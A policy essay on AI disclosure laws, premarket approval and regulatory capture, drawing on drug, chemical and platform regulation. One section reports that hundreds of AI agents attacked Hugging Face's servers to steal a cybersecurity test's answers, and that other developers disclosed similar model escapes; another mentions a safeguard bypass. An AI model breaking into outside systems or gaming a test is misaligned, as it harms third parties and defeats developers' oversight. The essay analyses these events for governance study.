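A report contains only what the firm chooses or has to write down. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, instead gives researchers access to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must give researchers studying risks to society access to data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data, which might include a platform's experiments on its own recommendations. They could make these requests only from October 2025, because the European Commission first had to write the detailed rules.

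In principle, this could have given outsiders Instagram's research on teenagers without an employee copying thousands of pages. But researchers have to know what to ask for, and a platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The platform can also hand over bad data. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had been giving researchers left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures did not match those in a report Facebook had published.

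The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. In October 2025 it announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. That December it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers. This was the first fine under the Act, more than two years after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms.

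### The AI laws compared

California's SB 53 has applied to frontier AI developers since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, unless Congress overrides them. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a code of practice sets out how developers can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

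| Law | What triggers a report | Who receives it | How soon | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Use of a listed chemical | The EPA and the public | Yearly | EPA inspectors | $25,000 a day at first |
| Section 8(e) | Firm learns of a substantial risk | The EPA | Immediately | Nobody routinely | About $25,000 a day in 1981 |
| US trial results law | End of a trial | The public | One year | Health agencies | $10,000 a day at first |
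| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | A researcher's request | The researcher | Varies | Regulators and the Commission | 6% of worldwide revenue |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | State emergency office, in confidence | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No outside audit; attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | State office | 72 hours | Attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million |
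| Illinois SB 315 | Safety incident; yearly audit | The state | Audits yearly from 2028 | Independent auditor | Civil fines |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws also require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which turns a voluntary promise into one that a state can enforce. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model. The group could make its case only because the framework was public. However, developers can reduce the risk of such accusations by promising less, and some frameworks have already become vaguer.

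AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). How well the audits work will depend largely on whom the auditors answer to and how much they are allowed to see.

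SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use only inside the company. Few older disclosure laws have a comparable requirement, and no customer or outside researcher could provide this information. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives the usual interval as three months, though a developer may propose another reasonable schedule. The state keeps the summaries confidential, and they cover only risks that the developer has assessed.

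The public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported in California. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the emergency office's first annual summary is due in January 2027. The office must leave out of the summary anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security (Counsel Stack). The state may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). In Europe, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026.

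### An attack that nobody had to report

The reach of a disclosure law depends heavily on which incidents trigger a report. In the best-known AI incident of 2026, Mission Local reports, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found a shared message board in July, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

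Under the law, a critical safety incident takes one of four forms:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

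LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that only the fourth could apply to the attack on Hugging Face. Even that is doubtful, because all its conditions must be met, and a model that breaks into another company's servers has not necessarily deceived its own developer.

Three of the four forms require someone to have been hurt already. The state wants the reports in order to prevent a worse accident, so this requirement makes less sense than it would if the purpose were to decide who pays. Airlines and pilots report near misses to help prevent accidents. A near miss can reveal the same fault in a procedure as a crash, and near misses are much more common.

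OpenAI disclosed the incident although no Californian rule required it to, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Voluntary reports can't show how common such escapes are. The article also says that OpenAI asked the state for a stronger law. The company may sincerely want one, and it would also bind rivals that have been less open.

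However, if a lower threshold required developers to report every occasion on which a model ignored an instruction, the emergency office would receive thousands of trivial reports and might overlook an important one. The office could deal with this by asking for full reports only of serious near misses and brief notices of the rest. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

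California has begun to revise its approach. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up AI safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

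### What the fines amount to

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or roughly $1.5 million an hour, and it has grown since. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is therefore worth about 40 minutes of the company's 2025 revenue. New York's maximum for a repeated violation is worth about two hours. The EU's maximum is much larger:

0.03 × $13 billion = $390 million, or about 11 days of revenue

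Fines per violation can add up, as they did for Meta in New Mexico, but a developer that hides one serious incident may have committed only one violation or a handful. Suppose that reporting the incident would delay a model by a month and cost the developer $200 million in sales. A $1 million fine would not deter the developer from hiding it, even if the state were sure to find out, but a $390 million fine would if the chance of discovery were above about one in two.

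The state laws may still work, because most large companies don't like breaking the law, and a developer caught hiding an incident could lose customers, staff and regulators' trust. The smaller fines probably deter carelessness better than deliberate concealment, because meeting a deadline takes little effort, while a developer with an alarming finding has the most to gain from silence.

### When publishing the hazard makes it worse

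Unlike a factory's emissions data, which does not help anyone pollute, a published weakness in the mathematics that protects bank transfers could help criminals steal. A law that made developers publish such a weakness immediately would be dangerous, but a developer that told nobody about it would leave everyone exposed.

Anthropic has taken both courses with its cryptographic findings, depending on who was using the affected system. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and another on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. The company published the attacks because neither affected any system in operation.

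Later findings did affect systems in use. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries that weakened some current cryptography but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to it (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, 2026, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*). The NSA urged the owners of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

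Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to them. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. Both said they would move their own systems to the newer cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

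Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports this kind of caution but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would give users less reason to trust it. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, also argues that mathematical discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has an interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

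If she is right, a confidential report buys time but can't protect anyone indefinitely. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that a hostile government or criminal group finds the same weakness. The chance that at least one does so within a year is:

1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 31%

The real figure could be much higher, given that two companies found weaknesses within months of each other. The time helps only if people use it to replace what is broken.

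Confidential reporting differs from secrecy because someone outside the firm learns of the hazard, has the power to act, and can check whether the firm has described it correctly. The people at risk learn what to do, even if they don't learn why. When DuPont kept its findings to itself, nobody who could have protected the neighbours knew that they needed protection. Software researchers who report a flaw to the manufacturer often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish it, so that the manufacturer can't ignore them.

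The cryptography case meets some of these conditions. The government knows about the weakness and has advised people to switch to newer methods. But in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that neither the companies nor the civilian agency that sets cryptographic standards has named the affected algorithms. He also complains that the independent experts who know are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. Other users have had to guess. One specialist, Filippo Valsorda, studied which methods the NSA wanted removed and inferred that the weakness might lie in 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family. Any advice on what to replace gives attackers some clue about where to look.

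Vague warnings also do harm. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe a week of conflicting statements that unsettled markets. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will break their systems by replacing them too quickly.

Deciding who should receive the disclosures is also hard. The NSA might want to exploit a weakness in encryption before anyone repairs it, whereas a regulator that learns of a toxic chemical has no use for it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened a published standard. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the agency has now stopped the companies' cryptography research and proposed that it get a "first look" at future findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* lists security clearances for such research among the rules under consideration. The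 companies' joint statement did not mention a halt to the research.

Outsiders can't yet check whether the companies reported "promptly", because the companies are withholding the dates, among other details. Publishing the dates wouldn't help an attacker much. The methods are harder to release safely, but a fixed release date would give slow organisations a reason to protect their systems sooner and would prevent the government from keeping the weaknesses to itself. Mid-2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have protected their own systems, would probably be too early for many hospitals and small banks.

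## Who has to prove that a product is safe or dangerous

A disclosure law can bring a hazard to a regulator's attention, but who carries the burden of proof determines whether the product can be sold while experts argue about the evidence. Premarket approval keeps a product off the market while doubts about its safety are unresolved, whereas the same product can stay on sale if the government must first prove harm.

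Both rules can cost lives. Suppose companies develop 100 medicines. Ninety-five would each save 100 lives a year, and the other five would each kill 1,000 people a year. An approval system delays every medicine by two years and catches four of the five dangerous ones. The delay costs 95 × 100 × 2 = 19,000 lives, and the medicine that slips through kills 1,000 people a year until someone proves that it is dangerous. Without approval, all five keep killing until then. If the proof takes T years, the deaths are:

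Approval: 19,000 + 1,000 × T

Proof of harm: 5,000 × T

Approval saves more lives if the proof takes longer than about four years and nine months. Approval therefore suits slow poisons such as lead better than products whose harm soon becomes obvious, although testing a fast poison also takes less time. The example leaves out medicines that companies never develop because testing costs too much, and harm that nobody can stop once it has begun.

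### Two disasters and two drug laws

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting chemical related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance but not whether it was poisonous, and no law required it to. The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA had the power to seize the stock only because it was mislabeled, since the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not.

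Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* quotes a letter in which a mother whose child had died begged President Roosevelt to prevent such sales. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But they did not need the FDA's approval. A company could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180.

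Richardson-Merrell, the American licensee of thalidomide, applied to the FDA in September 1960, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency the month before. She thought the safety data were thin and asked for more. Each time she judged the application incomplete, the 60-day review period restarted. Early in 1961 she read a British doctor's letter about nerve damage in patients and asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company contacted her or her superiors about 50 times. When it pressed her, she replied that the applicant had to prove the drug safe and that the FDA did not have to prove it harmful.

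Meanwhile, doctors abroad were seeing babies with missing or shortened limbs. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, asked the mothers what they had taken and warned Grünenthal about thalidomide in November 1961. The company withdrew it in West Germany less than two weeks later, after a newspaper reported his suspicions. In December, William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, described similar cases in a letter to *The Lancet* and asked whether other doctors had seen them.

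Kelsey had not known that thalidomide deformed babies, and the FDA did not then require a test that would have revealed it. Her questions delayed the drug for 14 months, and during that time people in other countries discovered the harm. The American approval process worked partly because people elsewhere had already used the drug. The same process would give much less protection against a product released in every country on the same day, as new AI models often are.

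The 1938 law also left a large gap by letting companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigation" without asking the FDA. Richardson-Merrell sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, who passed it on to about 20,000 patients. The FDA later counted 17 affected babies in the United States, though some of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

In October 1962, Congress closed the gap by requiring the FDA's explicit approval for every new drug. Manufacturers now had to show in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe. They also had to report side effects and obtain patients' consent to trials. The efficacy requirement came from a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been promoting to deal with high drug prices. It had little to do with thalidomide, which did help people sleep, but the scandal won the bill enough votes to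 pass. When the FDA later applied the standard to about 3,400 products that had gone on sale since 1938, it found that almost a third had no good evidence for any of their claimed uses.

### Chemicals stayed on sale

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden of proof on the government. The maker of a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production, but did not have to test it, and about 85% of the notices included no health data. The roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market could stay there. The EPA could order tests on one of them only after showing that it might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were widely exposed to it, which was often impossible without test data. By 2005 the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of these chemicals.

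To restrict a chemical, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the "least burdensome" remedy that would deal with that risk. Asbestos causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The EPA banned almost all asbestos products in 1989, after ten years of work that produced a record tens of thousands of pages long. The manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

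The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but objected that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not properly considered milder options, such as warning labels. They also said it had paid too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, including brakes that might not stop a car as well. The court calculated that, for some products, the ban would cost $30 million to $40 million for each life it saved. These were fair objections to banning a particular product, such as a pipe or a roof shingle. But if the EPA could spend ten years on a case about asbestos and lose, it was unlikely to win one about a less notorious chemical. It did not try to ban another existing chemical under this part of the law for about 25 years.

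The European Union took the opposite approach in 2007 with the REACH regulation, under the heading "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply data on its hazards, with more tests for larger amounts. The rule covers old chemicals as well as new ones, and companies have registered more than 20,000 chemicals. Registration is weaker than approval, because the EU's chemicals agency checks that each file is complete but examines only some in depth. A German government review found in 2018 that about a third of the files on the highest-volume chemicals broke the data rules in at least one respect. For most chemicals, European governments must still show an unacceptable risk before they can restrict one.

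Congress reformed the American law in 2016. The EPA no longer has to find the least burdensome remedy, must ignore cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable, and can order tests more easily. It must also reach a decision on each new chemical before production begins.

| Rule | What the firm must do before sale | What the government must show to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 | Submit evidence of safety and wait 60 days | The evidence is inadequate |
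| US drugs, 1962 | Show safety and efficacy, and obtain approval | The evidence is inadequate |
| US chemicals, 1976 | Give 90 days' notice, with no tests required | Unreasonable risk, and no lighter remedy would do |
| EU chemicals, 2007 | Register the chemical with data on its hazards | Unacceptable risk, except that firms must justify using some of the most hazardous |
| US chemicals, 2016 | Wait for the EPA's decision on a new chemical | Unreasonable risk, ignoring cost |

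The reform has worked slowly. The EPA is supposed to decide on a new chemical within 90 days, but congressional auditors found in 2023 that it met this deadline less than a tenth of the time. In March 2024 it banned chrysotile, the last kind of asbestos in American trade, but gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to stop using it. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to judge each use of a chemical separately and to consider workers' protective equipment, which would probably lead it to find fewer unreasonable risks.

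### When a court accepted risk as enough

A government that has to prove a product is dangerous can sometimes restrict it before showing that it has harmed anyone. In March 1976, seven months before Congress passed the chemicals law, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the EPA's limits on lead in petrol, which the Ethyl Corporation and other manufacturers had challenged. The EPA could not show that lead from petrol had by itself made anyone ill, because people also took in lead from food, water and paint.

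The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to control an additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm, and a three-judge panel agreed, two to one. The full court reversed that decision, five to four, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that to endanger people is to put them at risk, and that a small chance of a great harm could count as much as a large chance of a small one. He added that "awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation."

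The ruling allowed the reduction of lead to go ahead, but by then leaded petrol had been on sale for 53 years. The EPA also needed a good deal of evidence about lead in people's blood to persuade even five of the nine judges. The reasoning did not carry over to every law. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a limit on benzene in workplaces because the government had not shown a significant risk at existing levels. Much depends on the statute's wording, and "endanger" was far easier to satisfy than the test for asbestos. A similar word in an AI law would let a regulator act on a small chance of a very large disaster, if it could explain why it thought the chance was real.

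### What drug approval costs and misses

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman counted the genuinely new drugs that reached American patients before and after the 1962 amendments. The number fell from about 42 a year in 1951 to 1962 to about 16 a year in 1963 to 1970. He found little sign that the law had improved the average drug enough to make up for the drop, and estimated that it harmed patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines would.

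His critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962 and also fell in countries that had not changed their laws. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that each dollar of research produced fewer new drugs in both countries, but the decline was steeper in the United States. This suggests that the law caused some of the fall. FDA officials argued that only minor new drugs had become rarer, not important ones. Peltzman's method also relied on what doctors and patients were willing to buy, which is a doubtful guide when almost a third of the older products lacked good evidence.

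The fall continued long after the 1960s. Javorsky, who wants similar approval for AI, acknowledges that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. The number halved every nine and a half years on average, so a single law can't explain the fall, though she thinks regulators' growing caution contributed.

Regulators have reason to be cautious, because an official who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain it to Congress, whereas few people ever learn that a relative died waiting for a good one. AIDS patients, however, did know that people were dying waiting for treatment. In October 1988, more than 1,000 people protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments, and the agency sped up its reviews.

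Approval also misses dangers. A company that tests a drug on 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of seeing a side effect that harms one in 10,000. Vioxx passed the FDA's review even though the harm it did was much more common than that. A trial can also measure the wrong thing. In the mid-1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Doctors expected this to save the lives of heart attack survivors. When researchers later compared the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. Approval also assumes that people will use a drug as directed. The FDA approved the opioid OxyContin in 1995 with a label suggesting that its slow release would make it less attractive to abuse, but users found they could defeat the slow release by crushing the tablets.

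### The product, the trial and the endpoint in AI

Several researchers have proposed requiring government approval for frontier AI. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues that suggested requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. It also cites an essay by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson against an "FDA for algorithms". The institute's main report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), makes a good case that approval gives companies a stronger incentive to produce evidence than fines do. A drug company has to produce the evidence to enter the market, while a large technology company can budget for fines each year.

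The most careful test of the idea is by Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*. They define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a government licence depend at least partly on the results. They see four ways in which frontier AI fits it badly:

- It is hard to say what the regulated product is.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms.
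- Risks may spread from one system or user to others.
- Many different parties build, adapt and run a system.

Unlike a drug, which is the same molecule in every box, an AI model may be changed by its developer every few weeks, and customers can connect it to new tools, give it new instructions or, with open weights, retrain it. The FDA has some experience with this problem. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that the agency had cleared more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. Manufacturers of such devices can now ask the FDA to accept a plan for future changes in advance. But most of these devices do one job, such as finding signs of a stroke on a brain scan, and a regulator can set a pass mark for that much more easily than for a model that writes contracts, gives medical advice and finds flaws in software.

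The trial would be difficult too. Drug companies start with a few dozen people and move on to hundreds and then thousands. AI developers could copy this, and sometimes do, with laboratory tests, then a limited release to selected customers, then a general release. A staged release would probably reveal common faults but would be less useful for rare ones. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one conversation in ten million. Testers who hold 100,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, but if the public holds 500 million conversations a day, about 50 will fail daily. Hackers and terrorists also wouldn't take part in the trial, so testers would have to guess what they might try.

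A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures, such as deaths within five years. Nobody can run a trial whose endpoint is an epidemic, so evaluators measure a substitute, such as whether a model helps amateurs plan laboratory work, just as irregular heartbeats were a substitute for death. A model that does badly on this test might still help a skilled attacker, and one that does well might help nobody because the attacker can't get the materials.

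Carpenter and Ezell conclude that other kinds of AI regulation and better evaluation methods could help overcome some of these problems. *Certified Safe*, which cites their paper, still argues that requiring approval deserves serious consideration, in some cases before a developer may build a model. But it lists three urgent tasks that governments need to begin first, and four more that should come before approval applies to frontier models. The AI Now Institute similarly draws lessons from the FDA without treating it as a road map.

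Their objections are strongest against approving a model as safe in general. A regulator could more plausibly set endpoints for a few severe hazards, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids, and require the developer to show that the model and its safeguards stay within them. A trial of a few weeks could not measure emotional dependence and other slow harms, so these would still need monitoring after release and someone with the power to order changes. Javorsky also wants developers to keep reporting problems after release, and asks how anyone could recall "bytes" once they had spread. A developer can easily withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but recalling one is close to impossible once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

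### The American review of 2026

Congress has not passed a law requiring approval for AI models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that requires the NSA director to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Lawfare reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

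Participation is voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if developers decline to take part, the NSA defines the covered models too narrowly, or 30 days is too short.

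Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different law, on export controls, to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thinks the law could plausibly cover a model's weights, but doubts that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review also discusses why the rules fit poorly.

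The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got round Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said that no developer could prevent every narrow bypass, and that if one was enough for a recall, nobody could release a new model.

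Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. But the government had not published a standard for how serious a bypass had to be, so outsiders could not tell whether Fable had failed. Cato Institute (2026) notes that the government relied on verbal evidence and that nobody reported an expert-led evaluation. Just over a week before the letter, the White House had disclaimed any licensing requirement, and a developer that read the order could not have known it needed to pass this test.

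The department lifted the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. 9to5Mac reports that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, it also promised to let federal officials test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of bypasses. Such a scale could supply part of the missing endpoint, although the companies that have to meet it would write it.

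OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. That article argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so the review is not voluntary in practice.

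Think tanks with very different politics agree on this, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute, which calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, which is closer to the technology industry, says it predicted this when Trump signed the order. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration approves releases, although two other people said it had begun deciding who could use the newest models. Two cases in one month don't prove that every later model needed permission, but after Anthropic lost its best products overnight, a developer would be reckless to launch a similar model without asking the administration.

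If this is licensing, it lacks most of the features that make drug approval tolerable to drug companies. The FDA's powers come from a statute. The agency publishes guidance on the evidence it expects, companies can challenge a refusal in court, and outsiders can read many of the reviews afterwards. The White House completed its AI framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later withheld key documents despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. In October, Conner could not establish which models the framework covered or who had seen it (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

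The public also learns less about government test results. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an instruction to the Commerce Department's evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The review excludes open-weight models, according to *オープンウエイトは審査対象外* (2026) in the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch, even though these are the hardest to withdraw.

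It makes sense to keep test questions secret, because developers could train a model to pass a test if they knew them, but this doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, the grounds for refusal or the way to appeal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would keep the tests classified but publish the criteria for trusted partners. It also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. It proposes that government-funded research centres that take no money from developers check the assessments.

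Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent and fair process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in the month the letter arrived, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review, and describes two recent bills as early attempts.

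### Models in use before release

Approval before sale doesn't cover a model that its developer uses but doesn't sell. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment, and expect some of the most advanced models never to leave the company that built them. They examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could be read to include internal use. But rules for internal use appeared to be absent, so a developer that accepted this reading would still have little idea of what it must do. California has since required large developers to send the state summaries of their risk assessments for such models, but didn't give the state the power to stop the models from being used.

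Older industries have rules for products that are not yet on sale. Since the thalidomide disaster, an American drug company has had to tell the FDA before it gives an experimental drug to people. Today it submits its animal data and a plan for the trial, then waits 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. Laboratories that keep anthrax must register with the government whether or not they sell anything. In both cases, the duty begins as soon as people could be harmed.

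For AI, that moment might be when a developer connects a powerful model to the internet or lets it help to build its successor. A 30-day wait for every experimental version would nearly stop research, because developers produce so many. A single wait, when a new model first crossed a set level of capability, would slow research much less. Stix and colleagues recommend testing a model before internal use for signs that it is covertly pursuing its own goals, limiting who may use it and for what, and having an internal board oversee the decision. They also want companies to share test results with government agencies and prepare joint emergency plans. These recommendations are for the companies themselves, so a developer would still be judging its own evidence. LawAI goes further and calls for mandatory incident reports, investigations and more government visibility into internal use.

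The June order lets developers ask whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. However, it counts the 30 days of access back from a planned release to trusted partners, so the period would never start for a model that a developer kept to itself. The letter to Anthropic did restrict use inside the company, because it covered foreign employees. Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that some of these employees had helped create the models. Under the letter, as Anthropic described it, a Canadian engineer could not open Mythos 5 to repair a safeguard, while an American colleague could use the model for any purpose.

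## Regulatory capture and how to recognise it

Regardless of who carries the burden of proof, government officials must decide whether the evidence is good enough, and companies have a strong incentive to influence that decision. Critics often call the result regulatory capture, but people use the term for almost any decision they dislike, so an accusation of capture means little without a way to test it.

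### Stigler's market for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, giving politicians votes and money in return, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry might want from the state: subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against rival products (butter producers wanted the government to suppress margarine) and fixed prices. Limits on competitors were often worth more than subsidies, because new companies would enter the industry to share a subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new major airline start up since 1938.

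Voters put up with such rules because each voter loses so little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and earns ten companies $8 million each. The public loses $20 million more than the companies gain, but no consumer will spend an afternoon fighting over $1, while each company would spend a million dollars on lobbyists.

Stigler had limited evidence for his theory. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. This rule is hard to explain except as protection for the railways. Stigler also found that states generally allowed heavier trucks where rail journeys were longer and trucks threatened the railways less. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out a possible innocent explanation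 for this pattern, which is that thinly populated states have both longer rail journeys and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger.

A regulator's agreement with industry is weak evidence of capture. If companies are right in 60% of their requests, a regulator that decides every case correctly will side with them 60% of the time.

### A stricter test

Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI*, and the historian David Moss set a higher standard. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

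- what the public interest is, in terms that someone could dispute
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- that the industry meant this to happen and did something that plausibly caused a good part of it

By this standard, an industry has not captured its regulator merely by benefiting from a rule. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a letter from 1892, which scholars have often cited as proof that railways controlled the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulator in the United States. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the commission, because the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Olney was predicting how the commission would behave, so his letter does not show that the railways went on to control it.

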